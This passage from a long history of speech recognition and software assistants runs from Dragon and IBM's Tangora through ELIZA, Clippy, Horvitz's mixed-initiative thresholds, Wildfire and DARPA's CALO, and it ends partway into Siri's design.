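James Baker came to the same idea after seeing the trace of a voice on an oscilloscope in Janet's laboratory in 1970, when he was a mathematics student at Rockefeller University. He thought it an interesting pattern to decode. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) credits him with being the first to see that hidden Markov models might decode speech. The couple moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1972 for its computers, but disagreed with colleagues there who believed that a recogniser had to understand what was being said. Janet Baker remembered people objecting, "That's not speech or language, that's mathematics!" Who had the idea first matters little, since James Baker and the IBM group both published in 1975.

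His research system, Dragon, ran in April 1974. Reddy reports that it got 51% of sentences wrong over a wide variety of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay-I, and took five to ten times as much computing. Harpy was far more accurate two years later, so the results don't support Jelinek's later claim that Dragon was clearly the best of the recognisers built for ARPA. Harpy borrowed Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The best results of the 1970s therefore came from a hybrid, and a reasonable observer could still have expected hand-written grammars to win. Their weakness became plain only when researchers turned to ordinary prose, for which nobody could write a network of permitted sentences.

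IBM hired both Bakers in the mid-1970s. Their program there recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but needed about an hour of mainframe time per sentence. They wanted to try simpler products on real customers, but IBM's managers thought it was too early. In 1979 the couple left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which closed its speech business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems in their living room, with a mortgage, two small children and enough savings to last about 18 months.

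### Tangora's 20,000 words

IBM named its dictation system Tangora, after Albert Tangora, who in 1923 had typed 147 words a minute for an hour. To make the problem manageable, the group required users to pause after every word and trained the acoustic model separately for each user. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes a version that ran on a personal computer with extra processors and kept up with the speaker. Its output lagged about two seconds behind because the system could still revise earlier words based on later ones. It could correctly transcribe "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", which an acoustic model alone could not do because "two", "too" and "to" sound identical.

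Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that recognizing 20,000 words on a desktop machine was a leap forward for what the company called the world's most advanced project of its kind. The system had a word error rate of 5.4% in the test behind this claim, a real achievement given the difficulty of the text. The test sentences came from business documents by people whose writing was not in the language model's training text. The sentences had a perplexity of about 250, meaning that choosing each word was roughly as hard as choosing among 250 equally likely words, compared with 10 for random digits.

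But the seven speakers were all members of the research group, they were reading aloud, and every word in the test was in the system's vocabulary. In ordinary documents 2.4% of words were outside it, which alone would raise the error rate to nearly 8%. An unknown word also makes errors more likely in the words that follow, because the trigram model uses the wrong word to predict them. When Averbuch and colleagues tested a 5,000-word version on the same sentences, 6.2% of the words were missing from its vocabulary. Adding its usual errors on the other words, they expected an error rate of about 9% and got 10.2%.

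*Goats to Sheep* (1989), a study by Danis at IBM, tested whether practice could turn other speakers into Beek's "sheep", the people whose speech a recognizer transcribes accurately. Twelve new users read office sentences to Tangora over a month. Their error rates ranged from 4.5% to 14% on the first day and averaged 8.6%. By the fourth week the average had fallen to 5.6%, close to the researchers' own figure, though four users still had rates between 6.8% and 8.3%. Part of the gain came from retraining the system on each user's voice every week, and part came from Danis coaching the users to slow down, pause properly and pronounce the beginnings of words. The most successful users spoke at about 70 words a minute, half Albert Tangora's typing speed. Danis concluded that Tangora was not a "walk-up and use" system.

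### DragonDictate and the people who needed it

Dragon Systems had much less computing power. Baker and Baker's *Large Vocabulary Natural Language Speech Recognition in Software* (1987) lists its progress on ordinary office computers. In July 1984 a system with a 1,277-word vocabulary took 22 seconds to recognise each word and got 87.7% right. By November 1985 a 2,000-word system with a language model took 1.5 seconds and got 92.9% right. Each test used one speaker, so the figures are better evidence of how quickly the program got faster than of how accurate it would be for a new speaker.

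DragonDictate-30K followed at the end of the decade. *Dragondictate (TM)-30k* (Baker, 1989) describes a program that came with acoustic models for 16,000 common words and phrases and could be used without a training session. As the user dictated and made corrections, the program refined those models and added others, up to 30,000. It drew on an 80,000-word dictionary for spellings. It ran in nearly real time on a good personal computer with one added circuit board, but users still had to pause after every word. Janet Baker made fairly modest claims for it. She said it was slower than a skilled typist but usually faster than handwriting, and she expected it to suit professionals and executives who typed badly.

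Dragon's system was expensive at first. In *Speech's Price War*, an article in Speech Technology from about 1996, two consultants put the 1991 price, from memory, at about $10,000 for a package that included training and support but no computer. This may be why other accounts of the launch price differ. The later fall in price is better documented. One user paid $2,000 for the top edition in August 1994, and Garfinkel (1996), writing in the Boston Globe, lists the 30,000-word edition at $695.

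DragonDictate's most eager customers were people who could not type. MIT Technology Review mentions the actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed in 1995. Many others had injured their hands by typing. Some shared their experiences on mailing lists, and Crosby collected their posts between 1994 and 1996 in *The DragonDictate / Speech Recognition FAQ*. One, who had lost a job and a career to repetitive strain injuries, was using the program in law school to write papers of 50 to 100 pages and take three-hour exams, and another wrote that it had saved his career.

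Their accuracy figures vary widely. One reported 98%, which took months of use with the first version but only days with the second. Another could get no better than 75% from the Windows edition, however carefully he made corrections. A third guessed that he managed 15 to 20 words a minute after corrections. These are estimates from people with strong reasons to persevere, and someone with full use of their hands would probably have given up sooner. One employer gave every Dragon user a private office because people nearby could tune out a normal conversation but not words separated by pauses.

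DragonDictate could also control the computer. A user could define a spoken command such as "open file" and attach a fixed series of keystrokes to it. Later assistants used the same kind of template. For people who could not use a keyboard, DragonDictate was already a limited personal assistant, although they had to remember the exact phrases.

### How far machines were from human listeners

By the early 1990s many researchers thought the statistical approach had more or less solved speech recognition. Most speakers at a colloquium on speech technology held that the best laboratory systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that systems with human accuracy would look much like the current ones. Levinson (1995) disagreed in *Speech Recognition Technology*, objecting that recognisers converted sound into words without processing their meaning. He worked at Bell Labs, where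 John Pierce had made a similar objection in 1969. Levinson compared the recognisers to ancient astronomers' epicycles, circles upon circles that predicted where planets would appear but did not explain why they moved. He argued that a machine able to extract the meaning of a message would also be able to transcribe it.

He forecast that speech recognition would improve painfully slowly in the near term and produce "a fragile technology of relatively small commercial value in very special markets". He expected human-level speech recognition to be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a scientific revolution.

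Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, gathered the evidence that the colloquium had lacked. He compared the best published machine results on several kinds of recording with tests of human listeners on the same or similar material:

| Material | Human errors | Machine errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Spoken letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% |
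| Questions to a naval database, 1,000 words | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Business news read aloud, close microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news read aloud, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |

The ratios run from about 3 to 80, so "ten times worse" was a fair summary of some rows but greatly understated the gap in others. Neither column shows typical performance. The machine column uses a different system for almost every row, each tuned to its task, and the business news figures for people are majority votes among three listeners. A machine that gets one digit string in 140 wrong is useful, while one that gets 43% of the words in a conversation wrong is not, even though the digit machine compares far worse with people.

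Spontaneity caused much of the trouble. In one experiment that Lippmann cites, people held telephone-style conversations and then read out transcripts of what they had said. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Dictation users planned their sentences and spoke into a headset, so their speech was much easier to recognize than conversation.

Lippmann reported that listeners given sentences of random words, such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", got only 2% of the inserted words wrong. A machine with a similar vocabulary and no help from grammar got 17% wrong. The listeners did better without any meaning to go on, although Pierce had thought that people follow speech largely by guessing from context, and Levinson had wanted to put meaning at the centre of research. People were also better at using context, and beat trigram models by a factor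 of three or more in perplexity when guessing the next word in a text. But the nonsense sentences suggest that the machines had a more basic fault, because they were poor at telling one speech sound from another.

Later progress supports Lippmann's view more than Levinson's. The largest improvements came from neural-network recognisers, which were better at identifying sounds. By about 2023, leading systems had an error rate of roughly 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, not far from Lippmann's 4% for people. Reaching that level took about 30 years and did not first require a theory of meaning. Levinson had observed that technologists tend to be too optimistic about the near term and too pessimistic about the distant future. He was not too optimistic about the near term himself, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about the long term.

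### NaturallySpeaking

Dictation customers wanted to stop pausing between words, but predictions of when they could were either too early or too late. In 1976 Reddy forecast a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. Huang and colleagues, including Reddy, concede that the date was too early and the price far too high. In 1989 Janet Baker and her competitor Ray Kurzweil both told Garfinkel that a commercial product needed only computers ten times as fast. By 1996 Garfinkel had the faster computer but was still waiting for the product. Expert opinion had by then become more pessimistic. According to MIT Technology Review, pundits in the autumn of 1995 expected no such product on a desktop computer before 2000, and possibly much later.

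The Bakers had privately changed their minds in late 1993. They worked out how fast processors and memory were improving and concluded that the best desktop machines would be able to handle continuous speech within a few years. They sold a quarter of the company to the disk-drive maker Seagate and used the money to build a team of more than 50 scientists and engineers. Dragon NaturallySpeaking went on sale in June 1997. James Baker and his co-authors later wrote that it succeeded because Dragon had simplified known methods until they ran in real time on the computers people already had, not because of radically new algorithms with lower error rates.

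Dragon initially charged $700 for its program. IBM released its own continuous dictation program, ViaVoice, that August for $99, and Dragon cut its price to $299 and then $199. By the end of the year Dragon had sold 29,463 copies and IBM 46,182, though Dragon took in more money.

Dragon promoted the program with demonstrations and confident forecasts. At one event for technology writers, its lead designer, Joel Gould, answered a question about words that sound alike by dictating "Please write a letter right now to Mrs. Wright", and the program transcribed every word correctly. This worked well as a demonstration, but Tangora had used trigrams to distinguish such words ten years earlier, and Gould was a practised speaker wearing a headset. The company's managers predicted that within five years a computer without voice recognition would seem as primitive as one without a mouse, but five years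 later most people were still typing.

Lawrence Magid reviewed both programs for the Los Angeles Times in *Voice Recognition Improves, but Keep Your Mouse Handy* (1998). Around 1990 he had told a radio audience that fast, accurate recognition would not arrive that century, and he now admitted he had been wrong. The makers promised dictation at up to 160 words a minute. Magid found that the 1998 versions made relatively few mistakes, whereas the first NaturallySpeaking had made "a fair amount", but he gave no error rate, so his verdict can't be compared with a percentage in an advertisement. Users had to read to the program for at least half an hour before they started, and it kept learning after that.

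Magid then removed both programs from his computer. He kept reaching for the keyboard, especially for short pieces of text, and he found dictating more tiring than typing and thought he wrote worse that way. The likely error rate also supports his decision. In 1996 an IBM manager had said that practised users could reach 100 words a minute at 95% accuracy, which would still leave five errors to find and correct in every minute of speech. Dictation was well worth that effort for someone with damaged wrists, and Magid warmly recommended the programs to people who could not or did not want to type, but it was a poor substitute for fast typing.

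He also noticed how far this was from the computer in *Star Trek*. Before asking a PC to do anything, the user had to put on the headset, start the program and choose the right mode. Lippmann had explained part of the reason a year earlier: recognisers could not tell speech from other noises, and many would transcribe a passing sound as a well-formed sentence.

In 2000 the Bakers sold Dragon Systems to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech technology company, for shares then worth about $580 million. Within months, much of Lernout & Hauspie's reported revenue, especially from South Korea, turned out to be fictitious. The company filed for bankruptcy protection that November, and the shares the Bakers had accepted for 18 years' work became worthless. At the end of 2001 the American company ScanSoft, which later renamed itself Nuance, bought the Dragon technology from the bankrupt company for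 a small fraction of the 2000 sale price and continued to sell NaturallySpeaking.

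## 1966 to 2003: conversation programs, software agents and the Office Assistant

Dictation software only turned speech into text. Other researchers were writing programs, most of which took typed input, that could hold a conversation or take over some of a user's chores. The best known of the early programs was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and described in a 1966 paper.

ELIZA searched the user's typed sentence for keywords and answered from a script. Each keyword had patterns, and each pattern had replies with gaps to fill. If a user typed "I need some help", a pattern such as "I need X" could capture "some help", and the program would paste it into a question such as "What would it mean to you if you got some help?" It also swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your". A mention of a mother could prompt a question about the family. When nothing matched, the program asked the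 user to go on. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns statements back into questions, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

In *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid repeat the folklore that many people confided in ELIZA because they believed a person was replying. But in Weizenbaum's own best-known story, his secretary knew ELIZA was a program, having watched him work on it for months, and still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. One anecdote can't show how common such reactions were, but it suggests that people can respond to a program as if it understood them even when they know it is a program.

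Weizenbaum had not intended this effect. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and the program spread and became famous as a chatbot without any effort on his part. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they found an original printout in his archives and ran the program again on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer he had used. ELIZA had no access to anyone's files or calendar, so it could discuss a user's problems but not act on them.

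### Apple's film

In 1987 Apple showed a five-minute film called *Knowledge Navigator*, in which a professor prepares a lecture by talking to a tablet computer. A man in a bow tie appears on the screen, reports the professor's messages, finds research papers and puts through a video call to a colleague. John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, ended a speech with the film at a trade show for universities.

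Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, matches the technologies in the film to the products that later delivered them. Hugh Dubberly was the film's creative director, and his list is a fair starting point for separating what existed from what did not:

| Shown in the film | Available in 1987? | Later product |
|---|---|---|
| Network between universities | Yes, NSFNET from 1986 | |
| Scientific simulations | Yes, with specialist software such as MATLAB | Desmos, 2011 |
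| Linked documents | Partly, on a single computer with HyperCard | World Wide Web, 1993 |
| Video calls | Partly, with a special set-up | Skype, 2006 |
| Touch control | Partly, on a few machines | iPhone, 2007 |
| Shared work at a distance | Mainly in research demonstrations | Google Docs, 2006 |
| Tablet computer | No | iPad, 2010 |
| Folding touch screen | No | Royole FlexPai, 2018 |
| Agent that converses and acts | No | Siri, 2011; ChatGPT, 2022 |

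Apple's best computer that year had at most 8 megabytes of memory and no modem. IBM's Tangora came closest to the agent's speech recognition, but its users had to pause after every word.

The agent was in the film largely for dramatic reasons. Dubberly Design Office (2007) recalls that without it the professor would have been "silent and pointing mysteriously at a screen". The team had six weeks and about $60,000, and its tablet was a wooden model. They assumed that viewers would recognise the film as science fiction because the computer talked back. But Apple made several sequels, and Hewlett-Packard, Sun and AT&T made similar films. Dubberly's firm describes these films as marketing that helped sell computers by suggesting that the manufacturer had a plan for the future. Nobody had promised a date for the agent, a man in a bow tie, but he became a standard for real software.

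### Agents that learn by watching

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, worked on a much smaller version of the idea. In a 1994 article included in Elon University's collection of predictions, she forecast that the computer would become "an intelligent, active and personalized collaborator". She and her student Robyn Kozierok had described the method behind her agents in detail a year earlier, in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993). They conceded that existing techniques were far from producing the humanlike conversations in the computer makers' films.

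They thought neither of the two existing ways to build an agent was satisfactory. In the first, users wrote their own rules, for example to sort mail into folders, but they had to spot the opportunity, learn a rule language and update the rules whenever their habits changed. In the second, engineers gave the agent knowledge about the task and the user, which took an enormous amount of work, little of which could be reused in the next application. According to *Intelligent Software*, an article from the mid-1990s, 40 years of attempts to build agents the second way had not yet produced a commercial one.

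Maes and Kozierok instead had the agent learn from its user. They set two conditions for this to work, both of which handling mail meets. The user's behaviour must be repetitive, or the agent has nothing to learn, and it must differ between users, or an engineer could program it once for everybody.

Their mail agent stored every message the user handled and what the user did with it. It described each message by features such as the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user had already replied. When a new message arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored one, giving most weight to the features that had best predicted the user's past actions. If the sender usually determined the folder, for example, the sender counted heavily. The agent then predicted the action with the most support among the few closest messages, say five, with closer ones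 counting more.

It also calculated how confident it was:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n/N)

Here d₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of such cases. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding distance and number for cases with other actions. N is the number of cases considered, and n is how many of them are reasonably close to the new message.

Suppose a message arrives from a mailing list. Of the five closest earlier messages, the user filed four in a folder and deleted one. The nearest filed message is at a distance of 0.2, and the deleted one is at 0.8. If all five are reasonably close, the confidence in filing the new message is 1 − (0.2/4)/(0.8/1), or about 0.94. If the deleted message were at a distance of 0.4 instead, the confidence would be about 0.88.

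The user sets two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggests the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking and records the action in a report. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, the agent would file the message in the first case and only suggest filing it in the second. Users can set a separate pair for each kind of action, so a careful person might require more confidence for deletions.

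The agent could justify a suggestion by pointing to similar messages and what the user had done with them. Maes and Kozierok expected people to trust an agent more if it started out knowing little and improved while they watched, but such an agent gave new users hardly any help. Its confidence figure was a rule of thumb, not a probability, so 0.94 did not mean that the agent would be right 94 times in 100.

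In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, also in the Elon University collection, Maes said she suspected that her mail agent would become a product within two years. By 1997 she did have a commercial agent, Firefly, but it recommended entertainment. Users rated things they knew, and the program recommended what people with similar tastes had liked, a technique MIT News had described in two of her group's earlier services. Software that learned an office worker's habits remained mainly a research subject and became a central aim of the military-funded CALO project in 2003.

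### Maes against Shneiderman

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland was the most prominent critic of agents. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, get an immediate response and can easily undo their actions. He and Maes debated twice in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

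Maes argued that direct manipulation suited conditions that were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, a trained person typically used one computer and knew where every file was because they had put it there. The web had no such order and changed constantly, and many of its new users could not program a video recorder. She said that people with too much to do delegate, and that better controls don't remove the need to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would want somebody else to do it. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, could sell a second-hand CD for its owner. The owner might tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and wait most of two months before lowering the price.

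Shneiderman's main concern was that people will take responsibility for what a system does only if they can predict it. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it might have helped. He also thought that designers could not anticipate everything a person might want to notice. On his group's chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd lines turned out to be groups of people arrested for drugs on the same day, a pattern that designers could hardly have known to program an agent to look for.

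Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During the debate, a colleague used it to photograph the stage, not knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred. This gave Shneiderman a better example than he had planned. He divided the blame among the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer.

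Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software they run, and that users must be able to understand their agents and take back control. She also said she had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes did little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. This was a large concession, because Shneiderman's objection has much more force when an agent sends a letter or spends money without a set limit. A bad film recommendation wastes only a moment, and sellers on Kasbah had at least set a minimum price.

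By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said agents still needed well-designed visual interfaces, and Shneiderman accepted programs that adapted out of sight as long as the user interface stayed predictable. Shneiderman also urged researchers to run tests with real users doing real tasks, but neither presented a test comparing the two approaches.

Shneiderman's forecasts held up less well. He doubted that speech would become generally useful, because speaking commands takes up working memory that people need for the task, and he said that interfaces posing as people were not the future of computing. His views fit the products of 1997, when Microsoft had recently failed with Bob, which replaced the usual screen with a cartoon house and talking guides. But Siri and Alexa, which have names and voices, later reached a mass market.

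### Lumière and the paper clip

In January 1997, the month of the first debate, Microsoft shipped Office 97 with an animated helper called the Office Assistant. Its default character was a paper clip named Clippit, which nearly everyone called Clippy. Some of its technology came from Lumière, a project that Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had started in 1993.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it difficult. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned, and the experts then assumed they had guessed correctly and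 sent more of the same. With practice, the experts learned to say less and to begin their advice with "if you are trying to".

The team used these sessions to list clues that a user might need help, such as searching through several menus, stopping suddenly or undoing a recent action. They combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. A pause, for instance, might mean that the user was stuck or that somebody had walked into the room.

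An example with invented numbers shows how the clues add up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users would welcome help at a given moment. Sixty of them pause, and so do 180 of the other 900. A pause therefore raises the probability that a user wants help from 10% to 25% (60 out of 240). Suppose also that half of the 60 have been searching through menus, compared with a tenth of the 180. Among users who have both paused and searched, 30 want help and 18 don't, so the probability rises to about 63%.

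The prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program covered about 40 problems and gave less weight to clues as they aged. When the probability that a user wanted help passed a threshold, it opened a small window offering help. Users could adjust the threshold with a control like a volume knob. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared.

The Office Assistant covered far more ground, with up to thousands of possible goals in each program, but Microsoft left out much of what had made the prototype careful:

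- It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate how skilled the user was.
- It considered only a few simple, recent actions, where the prototype had looked for patterns over time.
- When a user typed a question, it analysed the words without considering what the user had just been doing.
- It did not use the probability that someone wanted help to decide when to offer it. The Bayesian results appeared only if the user asked.

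A separate set of simple rules produced the offers most people remember, in which a paper clip appeared uninvited when they typed "Dear" and offered to help with the letter. The rules did not account for how likely the user was to want help, and users commonly complained that the offer kept coming back after they had declined it.

By October 1998 the press was reporting that Microsoft's product managers had decided to drop the character because software developers despised it. But Microsoft did not turn it off by default until Office XP in 2001, with an advertising campaign that made fun of it, and did not remove it until Office 2007.

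Shneiderman could reasonably blame the cartoon character, and Horvitz could blame the lack of a decision about when to interrupt. Office 97 had both faults, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. But the experiment with the hidden experts shows that bad advice could do harm even without a character on the screen.

### When to act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out Horvitz's own approach using the example of Lookout, a prototype that read incoming email and could open the user's calendar to the right day or draft an appointment.

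Its designers trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that a user reading a new message would want the calendar.

An agent should act, on Horvitz's rule, only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than waiting or asking. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the agent either acts or waits. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, acting beats waiting when

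p × benefit of a right action > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action

which means that p has to be above a threshold:

threshold = cost / (cost + benefit)

Horvitz scores outcomes from zero to one, but the rule is easier to follow in seconds of the user's time. If opening the calendar correctly saves 20 seconds and closing an unwanted one takes 5, the threshold is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. If the interruption also breaks the user's concentration and wastes 20 seconds in all, the threshold rises to 50%. If the agent instead sends a colleague the wrong date, which takes three minutes to correct, the threshold rises to 90%.

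Asking first adds a third option. If a question takes 4 seconds to answer, asking gains 16 seconds when the user wants the action and loses 4 when the user doesn't. Comparing all three options gives these ranges:

| Cost of a wrong action | Wait if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | below 20% | never | above 20% |
| 20 seconds | below 20% | 20% to 80% | above 80% |
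| 180 seconds | below 20% | 20% to 98% | above 98% |

For a message with p = 60%, if a mistake wastes 5 seconds, acting saves 10 seconds on average and asking saves 8, so the agent should open the calendar without asking. If a mistake wastes 20 seconds, acting saves only 4 seconds on average, so the agent should ask.

Horvitz notes that an unwanted window bothers people more when they are concentrating on another task and less when they have a large screen. Lookout waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users wanted time to read them. When it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, so even an imprecise guess saved the user some work.

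Maes's two thresholds had already divided decisions into the same three options. Horvitz explained where the thresholds should be, and he points out that anyone who sets them by hand is implicitly judging how serious mistakes are. His rule depends on accurate inputs, though. An agent that estimates 90% but is right only 60% of the time will interrupt too often, and few users could say how many seconds they lose to an interruption. Horvitz describes how Lookout worked but reports no trial of whether it saved its users time. Lookout could also run with an animated character that spoke and listened, so he evidently did not think characters were the main problem.

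### Wildfire

One assistant of the period did work by voice, over an ordinary telephone. Wildfire Communications, a company near Boston, announced it in 1994 as an automated secretary for people such as stockbrokers and consultants. According to Michalski (1994), in *Platforms for Communication*, it was meant to help them never miss a call or forget an appointment, always have the right number, get through voicemail faster and meet colleagues easily. He called it a glimpse of the future that was not a "wishware video".

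A user dialled in to Wildfire once and stayed connected. Saying "Wildfire" activated the system, much as a wake word does now, and after "call" it asked short questions about whom to call and where. If someone else rang during a call, the system played the new caller's recorded name so that only the user could hear it. The user could then answer or let Wildfire take a message.

Wildfire managed this with very limited speech recognition. At any point the designers expected the user to say one of about six things, and they tried to keep the allowed vocabulary to three dozen words or fewer. They worded questions so that people would answer "yes" or "no", and treated a phrase such as "what's it say?" as a single word. One recogniser handled digits from any speaker, another handled common commands, and a third learned how each user pronounced the names of contacts. Harpy's designers had also gained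 accuracy by restricting what people could say, but Wildfire's questions made the restricted exchange feel like a conversation.

The first Wildfire systems cost $1,500 to $2,000 per user, so the company developed a version that telephone networks could share among many customers. According to RCR Wireless, the company forecast that a $2.3 million system would bring a phone company a net return of $8.5 million in the first year. Only $1.1 million of the expected income was to come from fees for Wildfire itself, and another $4.8 million from customers making and completing more calls.

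The British network Orange launched Wildfire in July 1999 for a one-off payment of £10. Gregson's *UK's Orange Launches Wildfire with Star Wars Ads* (1999) puts the marketing budget at $15.5 million, including advertisements before every screening of the new *Star Wars* film. Orange's chief operating officer, Bob Fuller, predicted in The Register's *Orange adds Wildfire virtual PA to mobiles* (1999) that many services would run on spoken commands and that keypads would "seem old-fashioned and cumbersome".

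Six years later, people were still pressing keys, and in May 2005 Orange announced that it would close Wildfire because of declining numbers. *Goodbye Wildfire* (2005), a blog post by a disappointed customer, puts the remaining users at 10,000. As with DragonDictate, some of the most loyal users had few alternatives. The Register's *Orange blasted for extinguishing Wildfire* (2005) quotes Kate Crofts, who was registered blind and relied on the service to manage her phone book and make calls. She asked Orange to keep it running or provide an equally accessible replacement at no extra cost. According to The Register's *3 launches SpinVox voice2text* (2005), Orange shut Wildfire down that July, on the day a rival network announced a service that turned voicemail into text messages.

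## 2003 to 2014: from a military research project to Siri

In July 2003, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded Harpy under its older name, ARPA, set out to build an assistant that would learn its user's job. It called the programme PAL, which stood first for Perceptive Assistant that Learns and later for Personalized Assistant that Learns. DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for SRI, one of its speech contractors from the 1970s, and $7 million for Carnegie Mellon, each for the first phase of a five-year contract. SRI's money also covered 20 subcontractors, including MIT, Stanford and Boeing. SRI's project became known as CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant.

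Pattie Maes's mail agent had learned from what one person did in one program, but CALO was supposed to learn how a person's whole working life fitted together. The Kurzweil Library's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) lists three jobs for CALO: managing information about the user's main people and projects, making sense of meetings, and learning to automate routine tasks. The jobs depend on each other. For example, an assistant that has learned that Kim runs the budget and that the budget review is on Thursday could find the right spreadsheet before the meeting, while a mail filter learns only which folder Kim's messages go in. CALO also had to adapt to each user without engineers reprogramming it.

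Adam Cheyer, the project's chief architect, told Red Herring (2006) that about 150 leading experts would create software that would "make fewer errors, be more flexible, and have the ability to learn". DARPA hoped for more. In a 2009 version of its *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* page, it said that a command centre needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers, and suggested that successful assistants could "eliminate the need for large command staffs".

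### Testing an assistant that learns

DARPA planned yearly evaluations from the start, having failed to settle the tests for its 1970s speech programme in time. One of the clearest results comes from Carnegie Mellon's half of PAL, an assistant called RADAR that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. In *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007), Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers took over from an absent conference planner. The four-day conference had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. The volunteers had two hours to deal with 107 emails, 42 of them irrelevant, while they rescheduled talks, corrected the website and wrote a briefing for the conference chair. Outside evaluators devised a formula to score the volunteers' work from 0 to 1, with two thirds of the weight on the schedule.

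| Tools | Volunteers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 29 | 0.452 |
| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.492 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.605 |

Learning accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over ordinary software. The experiment was the kind of test with real users that Ben Shneiderman had asked for in 1997. But junior members of the project had trained RADAR beforehand, so the experiment shows that knowledge learned from some people can help a stranger through a crisis, but it doesn't show that an assistant can pick up one person's habits over months of work. RADAR also changed what people chose to do, and not always for the better. Only 28% of those using the learning version wrote the briefing, compared with 56% of those using the version without learning.

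CALO's calendar assistant, PTIME, was designed to learn personal habits. A user typed something like "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and the program turned it into a set of constraints, any of which it could relax if no time satisfied them all. It typically displayed ten possible schedules, some of which moved existing meetings, and used the user's choice as evidence of their preferences. Someone who kept choosing schedules that left mornings free would see more of them near the top of the list.

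In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, Yorke-Smith (2018) reviews six years of this work, in which he took part. The team had mostly measured how much learning improved PTIME's performance in a controlled imitation of office life. He and his colleagues came to think that CALO's evaluation had focused too little on whether the technology was useful and usable. A program's learning score can rise every year while the program remains too awkward for anyone to keep using. The team had also not realised at first how robust an assistant must be before people will use it long enough to teach it anything.

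SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the cost of PAL at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers. Writers often give that sum for CALO alone, but it seems to include RADAR. PAL produced a great deal of research and CALO Express, a version of CALO that worked with Outlook and PowerPoint. Gunning, a programme official, told the military electronics association AFCEA that DARPA was also starting to apply the work to systems such as the Army's Command Post of the Future, but command centres kept their large staffs. The best-known result was Siri, a small company that gave up most of the learning planned for CALO.

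### Siri's model of a restaurant booking

SRI spun off Siri, Inc. in 2007. According to SRI's *Siri*, the company raised $24 million in two rounds. Its founders, Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber, called their product a "do engine" to distinguish it from a search engine. A timeline by the engineering society ASME dates the iPhone app to February 2010.

Siri's first prototype ran on Active, a platform that SRI had developed with the Swiss university EPFL. CALO was meant to learn an office worker's job, whereas Siri handled everyday errands that its engineers had described in advance. Gruber, Cheyer and colleagues explain the design in a patent application, *Intelligent Automated Assistant* (2012). It centres on domain models, each of which describes the things involved in one kind of task, the words people use for them and the services that can supply them.

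Suppose a user asks for "a table for two at an Italian place near my office on Friday at seven". The model connects the request to the booking like this:

| Words | Place in the model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "Italian" | Cuisine of a restaurant | Search a restaurant guide |
| "near my office" | Location of a restaurant | Limit the search, using the user's saved address |
| "table for two" | Party size of a booking | Check for free tables |
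| "Friday at seven" | Date and time of a booking | Check for free tables |

The program uses the model to interpret the user's words. "Italian" alone could refer to a film or a language lesson, but "table for two" fits only a restaurant, so the program chooses that meaning. The model also lists what a booking requires, so the program can ask for the time if the user leaves it out.

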